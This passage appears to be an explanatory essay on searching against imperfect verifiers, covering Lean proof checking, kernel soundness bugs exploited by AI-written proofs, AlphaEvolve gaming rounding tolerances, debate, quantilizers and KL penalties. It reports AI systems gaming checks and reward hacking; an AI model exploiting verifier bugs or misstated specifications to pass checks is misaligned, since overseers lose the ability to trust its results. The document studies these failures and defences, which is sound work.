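OpenAI set some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. This is a sensible way to search when the proofs are checked exactly, because the check should reject any proof of a false theorem, however much effort went into it. If a human reviewed the proofs instead, the agents might produce a persuasive argument for each answer.

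In the same month, a commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that mathematicians already had a promising approach to Navier–Stokes, and that knowing which path to explore shrinks the search enormously. OpenAI also started after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It moved more agents to Navier–Stokes once a smaller group had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and gave them that solution to build on. This guidance helps explain the success. The check made it safe to search on a huge scale, but the search still needed a base distribution in which a proof was not too rare to find.

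The other major example concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that computers need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Hundreds of papers relied on it. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found a refutation on 16 October 2026, and OpenAI had checked it in Lean by the next day. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day as OpenAI. The Lean check had an advantage over expert judgement because many reviewers would have expected any such proof to be wrong.

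A checked proof can still leave people without an explanation. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking.

These successes are strong evidence that large searches with exact checks can find rare good solutions, but they don't show how often such searches succeed. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, each found for less than $2,000, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If the check is exact, those unreported failures affect only our estimate of how often the search succeeds. An imperfect verifier would also leave the successes in doubt, because a false-accept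 rate of 0.1% would produce about ten accepted proofs from 10,000 failed attempts.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone states the leap-year rule as "divisible by 4" and leaves out the exception for century years. Lean will accept a proof that a program follows this rule in every year, even though the program will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year.

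Some mistakes of this kind are harder to see. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because the answer has to be a natural number too. Someone who wants to prove that one quantity is never smaller than another might write that their difference is never negative. If both quantities are natural numbers, that statement is true even when the first is smaller. A strong search would find the trivial proof immediately, since it is much easier than proving the intended claim.

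Verified software has the same gap. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, though it would fail the library's test suite, which the AI's version passed. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me, 2026) reports that 105 million automated runs with unusual inputs found no bug in the verified code. They did find two problems that the theorem didn't cover, a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash an unverified part of the program that reads archives.

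A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version of OpenAI's refutation proves a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper. The weaker limit still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the stronger one has to trust the written argument.

People can often check a statement even when they can't check its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Other people had written that definition, so it could not have been a product of the search. Sutherland also checked whether the result could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably expose a faulty definition. People still have to judge whether the statement is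 the right one, but they can do so by reading a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the system. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group.

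For these, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment and exports it as plain data that can't run any code. Finally, it checks the exported proof with the kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

The extra care is necessary because Lean's ordinary display can mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof exploits an error in a text-handling function outside the kernel. Listing the assumptions behind the proof reveals the trick.

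A more serious case involved a bug in the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for halving or tripling numbers always leads to 1. The proof exploited a missing check, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug allowed a proof of any statement, even when comparator was used to check it.

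Lean's usual protection against such bugs is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people. The fake disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, by exploiting a different bug in it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the second bug. A third checker, Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel's design.

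Two separately written proof-checking kernels will rarely both accept the same honest mistake by chance. Multiplying their false-accept rates is justified only for such mistakes, because a generator that has found a bug in each kernel can build one proof that exploits both. Similarly, a search can find a world that both passes an automatic filter and impresses the inspectors.

A kernel, unlike a persuadable reviewer, can be repaired and rerun on everything it has accepted. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. There has also been progress on prevention. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

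*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on whether this will be enough. Max, who works on cybersecurity and formal methods, predicts that within a year a flawed AI-written proof of some significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experts. He expects companies to train models against Lean, and training tends to produce models that cheat. Thomas, who works on Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but bets that experts will notice quickly because such tricks are brittle. For example, the faulty definition from the Collatz proof produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written in ordinary Lean code. He admits he has thought less about misstated theorems.

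I think Max's worry is the important one for training, even if Thomas wins.

A trick that experts would spot in two days could still earn a reward thousands of times during a training run, where nobody reads the proofs.

### Numerical verifiers

Many searches use a verifier that computes a score instead of checking a proof, and these searches can exploit rounding errors in the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs using language models and keeps the ones that score best.

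Tao described two of the problems in an account of the work. One was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The verifier accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. The other was to find the largest sofa that can get around a corner in a corridor. A verifier that checks the sofa's position only at separate moments can miss times in between when the sofa passes through the wall.

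The fix was to make the verifier err on the side of rejection. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, and interval arithmetic tracks a range certain to contain the true value. For the sofa, the researchers counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout, so a sofa's score may be slightly too low but never too high. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

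### Checking by asking questions

A verifier can sometimes check a claim that it couldn't settle alone, by questioning whoever made it. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She can test this as follows.

1. She shows him one ball in each hand.
2. She hides them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
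3. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the colours differ, he will always be right. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Forty rounds reduce it to about one in a trillion. By then she has excellent evidence of a difference she can't see.

This procedure is an *interactive proof*. Its rounds are independent because she tosses a new coin each time, after he has made his claim, so each round halves the chance of accepting a false claim. Someone who searched through a million false claims would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of getting one past 40 rounds. Panels of language-model judges lack this independence, which is why adding judges helps so little.

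Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such methods let a verifier with modest computing power check any answer that a computer could find with a modest amount of memory, even if finding it would take an extremely long time. The honest prover, however, may need that much time.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to learning from data, with provers that have realistic resources. A company supplies a rule for predicting something, and the customer wants to know whether it is nearly as good as the best rule of its kind. The customer can easily estimate the rule's error on a random sample, but an error of 15% could be excellent or terrible, depending on what the other rules can achieve. The company therefore has to provide evidence that none of the other rules is much better.

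A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the rules predict that a student will pass an exam if they studied for at least some number of hours. The company proposes ten hours, which turns out to be wrong for 30% of students, and makes two further claims:

- 15% of all students studied for less than ten hours and passed.
- 15% of all students studied for ten hours or more and failed.

Every cut-off is wrong about everyone in at least one group: the first if the cut-off is ten hours or more, and the second if it is ten hours or less. Every cut-off therefore has an error of at least 15%, so the company's rule has at most twice the error of the best one. The customer can check both claims without trying any other cut-off, using a random sample of about 1,200 students to estimate each share to within about two percentage points.

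For a richer class of rules with many cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking takes far fewer random examples than learning. For another class, the prover needs to choose which examples to have labelled, while the verifier can use random ones. But they construct a third class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning, so a helpful prover doesn't always make the verifier's job easier.

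### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Each side has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to examine the whole argument.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts. The first gives a total for each half, and the second picks a half whose total it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt. The judge can read that receipt instead of all 1,024, and an honest debater wins every time.

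Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing those pixels. The judge identified 88.9% of the digits correctly, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

In a later test using language, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, using quotations that the judges could trust. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone could see the same material. The models in these tests are old by now, but the results suggest that debate may help less reliably in alignment research, where a reviewer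 usually has the whole proposal and the difficulty is in judging it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The debate about receipts works because the honest debater can add up each half and see which total is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described *obfuscated arguments*, where this kind of check isn't possible. A dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps that contains a flaw, and neither side knows where it is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but have no way to show the judge a false step.

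Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and picking one at random will lose half the time. The odds get worse quickly with more rounds. In this case the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but there may be no such shortcut in a dispute about physics or an alignment plan.

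Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

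In the factoring example, the estimator can give each half a 50% chance of containing the factor. To win, the prover must show that one of these estimates is off in a particular direction, but it doesn't know where the factor is either, so its ignorance of the flaw no longer helps it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest debaters can succeed with about as much computing power as their opponents.

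The main assumption is *stability*, which means small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 steps, all true and all necessary. An estimator that gives each step a probability of 99.9%, and treats them as independent, gives the conclusion only a 37% chance of being true. Every estimate is nearly right, so the prover gains almost nothing by disputing any one of them. An argument with several separate lines of support would survive these errors better. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every true claim has a stable argument, and the method still needs people to judge the smallest claims accurately. It also assumes that training produces debaters that play the game well.

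### What can be stated or split up

Exact checks are possible when people can fully specify what they want. They can do this for mathematical theorems and many properties of software, such as whether a program gives the same results as a slower, trusted one. Other claims have no useful formal proof but can be split into parts that people can check, as a company's accounts can. Much experimental research can be partly checked this way. A reviewer can rerun a calculation or repeat a measurement, though this won't reveal an assumption that everyone shares.

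Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers might use an interactive proof to show that an AI design matches what people want before switching it on, without having to write down what that is. In the exam example, the customer only looks at which students passed and never defines what makes a student pass. In the same way, people might judge a sample of an AI's possible actions one at a time.

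This requires accurate judgements of individual cases instead of a definition. People can probably judge many everyday actions accurately, but they can't easily judge a plan whose effects take decades to appear, or a proposed definition of deception that seems right but fails in situations nobody has imagined. A random sample can also miss the cases that matter most. An AI that behaves well in 99.9% of cases would pass most such checks, and the other 0.1% could include every case in which it is able to do lasting harm.

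## Searching less hard

When nobody can build an exact check, another option is to keep the imperfect verifier and select less strongly for high scores. Chemists do this when they test molecules from a wide range of ranks instead of only the top scorers. Several general methods limit a search in a similar way. Some have a proof of how much harm the limit prevents, but all of them miss some good solutions that a harder search would have found.

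### Taking any acceptable candidate

*Satisficing* means settling for a candidate whose score reaches a set threshold. The search returns either the first such candidate or a random one. The chance that the result is good is the fraction of candidates above the threshold that are good, whereas for best-of-N it depends on the fraction that are good among the highest-scoring candidates.

In the earlier example of a rare, large error, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and one candidate in 10,000 scores 100 points too high. With a threshold of 2.5, about 0.62% of candidates pass on their true value and 0.01% pass because of the error, so only 1.6% of accepted candidates are flawed. The first acceptable candidate appears after about 160 draws on average, and its average true value is 2.8, compared with 0.9 for the highest-scoring of 30,000. The result of a satisficing search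 also doesn't depend on how many more candidates it could have drawn.

But the threshold has to be moderate. If we raise it to 4, only 0.003% of candidates pass on their true value, so 76% of accepted candidates are flawed and the average true value drops to 1.0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that raising the threshold indefinitely makes selection useless if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

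If errors have light tails instead, satisficing passes over better candidates. When true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate picked at random from those scoring at least 3 has an average true value of 1.75, compared with 3.44 for the highest-scoring of a million candidates.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

An agent that acts in the world might reach its threshold in an extreme way. Building a second agent that maximises the score would usually be good enough, so a satisficer has no reason to avoid it. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) was designed with this problem in mind. It starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, it ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from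 the top fraction q. (In this section q is always the fraction kept, not the share of spurious candidates.)

The guarantee has a two-line proof. Let B(x) be the probability of candidate x under the base distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(x) any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer never picks candidates outside the top fraction and picks those inside it 1/q times as often as before, so

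Q(x) ≤ B(x) / q for every x, and therefore

expected cost = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(x) c(x).

For example, let q be 1%, and suppose a random draw from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability one in a million. The quantilizer then causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. This bound holds for any kind of disaster, including one nobody thought of when designing the score. A system told to reduce cancer rates might find that spreading some other fatal illness would work. If people would almost never do this or build a maximiser, a quantilizer based on human actions will rarely do either.

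But the same inequality also limits good outcomes. If a share p of the base distribution is good, the quantilizer returns a good candidate with probability at most p/q. With p at one in a million and q at 1%, that is at most one in 10,000, even if the score ranks every candidate perfectly. A 50% chance of success would require a q of two in a million or less, which would raise the bound on the risk of disaster to at least 50% as well. A quantilizer can do somewhat better than the base distribution, but it can't reliably find solutions much rarer than q.

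Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among methods with the same guarantee. A method that made some candidate more than 1/q times as likely as before would break the guarantee if the cost fell only on that candidate. Every method with the guarantee must therefore keep each candidate within that cap, and the best it can do is give the top scorers as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought this theorem was the important part of the work. It applies when a safe policy is easy to specify but people know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Someone who knows more about what could go wrong may be able to do better.

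The guarantee gets weaker over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, and an agent quantilizes each action separately with q at 10%. Each action can become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. That assumption excludes plans that do harm only once all their steps are in place.

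Demski and Garrabrant express the guarantee in terms of the proxy's error. If the average error under the trusted distribution is at most c, a quantilizer overestimates the value of its pick by at most c/q on average. They compare this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody inspects the apple. But they worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. The earlier examples show how this could happen. The table gives the average true value of the candidate that a quantilizer returns.

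| Fraction kept (q) | Normal errors | One candidate in 10,000 overrated by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 3.06 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0 |

In the last column, each tightening improves the results until flawed candidates fill the entire top fraction. The improvement over the first three settings would encourage someone to try the fourth.

A quantilizer also doesn't protect against mistakes that are common in the base distribution. Imagine a programmer who forgets the century rule in 3% of leap-year programs, and a score that rewards passing the ten tests and being short. The programs without the rule pass and are shorter, so a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% could return only those programs. *When to use quantilization* considers agents that learn from a teacher's demonstrations and reward function, and assumes that this doesn't happen, because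 teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function but ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for mistakes people know about, but a programmer who has never heard of the century rule will leave it out of both the program and the tests.

### Staying close to a base model

Developers who train language models on human ratings often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They maximise

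average proxy score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence between the trained model P and the base model B is

Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / B(x) ),

summed over all possible outputs x. It is small if the trained model makes fairly common outputs somewhat more common, and large if the model regularly produces outputs that the base model almost never would.

The divergence is an average over the trained model's outputs, so a very rare output can become many times more likely while barely increasing it. Kwa and colleagues use this to prove that the penalty can fail completely. If the proxy score has a heavy tail, some model can reach any chosen average score while keeping the divergence as close to zero as one likes, and its true value may be no better than the base model's.

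For example, suppose that the base model's scores follow a power law, with an output scoring above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 are then one-in-a-billion events. Producing them 1% of the time instead adds at least 10 to the average score and requires a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. Scores above a million are even rarer, but producing them once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10 and requires only 0.0003 nats. A model that did this would behave as before 99.999% of the time, so users would get almost no benefit from its higher proxy score. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), adding 10 points this way requires close to 10 nats, however extreme the outputs are.

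The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. In the one ambiguous case, the inputs were random strings of text, which a language model would be unlikely to write. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. But they could search only a tiny part of the space, and these models are now old.

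Capping the score would prevent this failure but can introduce a new error. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards gets the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Light tails don't guarantee success either, because the error may depend on true value. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose true value is between −1 and 1 but is exact for all others. An error of 6 is then far more likely than a true value of 6, so nearly all very high scores go to mediocre candidates. However strict the selection, the average true value of the selected candidates never exceeds 1. Because reward models seem to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. They conclude that the KL penalty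 can't by itself explain why training on human ratings has worked as well as it has.

Best-of-N is less exposed to the most severe version of this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a score exceeds t with probability at most 2 × exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K is a constant and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The average score of the best of N candidates then grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ). When θ is 0.5, a heavy tail, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises this bound about fourfold. Limiting KL divergence gives no such bound when θ is below 1.

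This result is weaker than it may sound, because the tail assumption excludes power laws and the bound applies to the proxy score instead of the true value. A small best-of-N search can't produce an unlimited score, but under the same heavy tails its winner may still be no better than a random candidate.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to replace the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. One version is

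ln Σ P(x) × ( P(x) / B(x) ).

The trick that raised KL divergence by 0.0003 nats raises this measure by about 18 nats. Other versions of the measure give even more weight to large increases, and the most extreme version depends only on the largest increase for any output. Limiting that version to ln(1/q) gives exactly the quantilizer's cap, so a quantilizer and a KL penalty are two ends of the same family.

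Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model with KL and Rényi penalties, using a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true score. When they stretched the proxy scores to have heavy tails, the true score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. They saw the same pattern when they trained a model to find nonsensical strings that a reward model scored highly. These experiments were deliberate stress tests, so they show that the choice of penalty can matter, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

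### Stopping early

Another way to limit a search is to stop it before the true value starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop for agents in small simulated environments. It represents each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and behaviour further along that direction earns more reward.

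Training on a proxy moves the agent roughly along the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the agent improves by both measures at first. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid and has to turn, moving along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. It may turn again at each new face. Every turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and at some point the true reward may start to fall.

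Suppose we know that the directions of the proxy and the true reward are at most θ apart. Training should stop when the proxy score is rising at less than sin θ times its steepest possible rate. If θ is 30°, that threshold is half the maximum rate. At the threshold, the agent is moving at 60° to the proxy's direction. A true reward 30° to the other side of the proxy would then be at right angles to the agent's path, and would fall if the agent turned any further from the proxy's direction.

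Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grids, trees and random environments. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops optimization once any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

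The guarantee also requires a correct limit on the angle. If the true reward is further away than assumed, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule. Experts can estimate the angle by judging some of the agent's behaviour, but this requires at least occasional access to the true reward.

### Penalising unusual candidates

*Soft best-of-N*, which Khattar and colleagues tried on their robots, spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates so that no single overestimate decides the result. *Pessimistic selection* lowers the scores of candidates that the verifier is likely to score inaccurately, then picks the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

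Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second, smaller network. They train it to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers, and it predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on. The adjusted score is

reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

They had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each problem in three sets. The second network was trained only on answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

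| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and made it smaller on the other two sets. But the last row makes me doubt how much we can learn from this method about good reward models. On two of the three sets, picking the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining the two, so this reward model did more harm than good there, and it is easy to improve on a bad score by relying on it less.

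Pessimism can also work against good solutions when they are rare. A correct proof of a famous conjecture would look very different from the usual attempts, but so would a nonsensical string that exploits the verifier, so a penalty on unusual answers would lower the scores of both. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for treating all unusual answers as equally suspect. Their own penalty is more selective, but results on school mathematics can't show whether it would avoid penalising a real discovery.

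### When best-of-N is already good enough

These alternatives are unnecessary if best-of-N with a well-chosen N does as well. Earlier theoretical work found that it doesn't, at least when the goal is a high average true value. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion when the goal is a high *win rate*, which is how often the selected response beats a random one from the base model.

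The possible shortfall in win rate has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a longer search is more likely to find responses as good as those of a better model. The other is roughly proportional to N times the share of response pairs the proxy misranks. At the best N, the total is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest shortfall any method could guarantee from the same samples and scores. The same is true for average reward when each response is either right or wrong.

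The two aims differ because a response that loses a comparison counts as one loss, however bad it is. Suppose a model's advice is slightly better than usual 99% of the time and ruinous the other 1%. Its win rate is 99%, but its average value could be terrible. The result is therefore reassuring for chatbots that people compare side by side, but much less so for searches where one spurious solution could do great damage.

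Even for win rate, too large an N makes the result worse. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by score, which is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Increasing N then no longer adds to the error, because it only makes the method closer to an exact quantilizer. They expect people to keep using ordinary best-of-N where a large N isn't a problem, because M needs tuning just as N did.

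### Choosing the limit

Every method here requires someone to choose a setting, and the best choice depends on true value, which the search can't measure. The turnover formula for best-of-N is too rough to use as a limit, Goldilocks' Law doesn't give one, and tests on a sample usually miss rare errors.

Quantilizers have an advantage here, because one can choose q without knowing anything about the score, by dividing the rate of harm under the base distribution by the risk one is willing to take. If the rate of harm is one in a million and the acceptable risk is one in 10,000, q should be 1%. But to be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in a million, one would need about three million harmless examples. Such a record may exist for ordinary human actions, but none exists for proposals to align a new kind of AI, so people would have to guess the rate.

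Competition makes restraint harder even when the right limit is known. With normal errors, a company that quantilizes at 1% gets an average true value of 1.88, while a rival that takes the highest-scoring of a million candidates gets 3.44, so the rival's product is better. With heavy-tailed errors, the rival's product may be worse, but its proxy score will still be higher. If customers see only that score, the cautious company would lose business even when its product is better. If the rival's spurious solution also harms people who never bought it, the cautious company's restraint does not prevent that harm.
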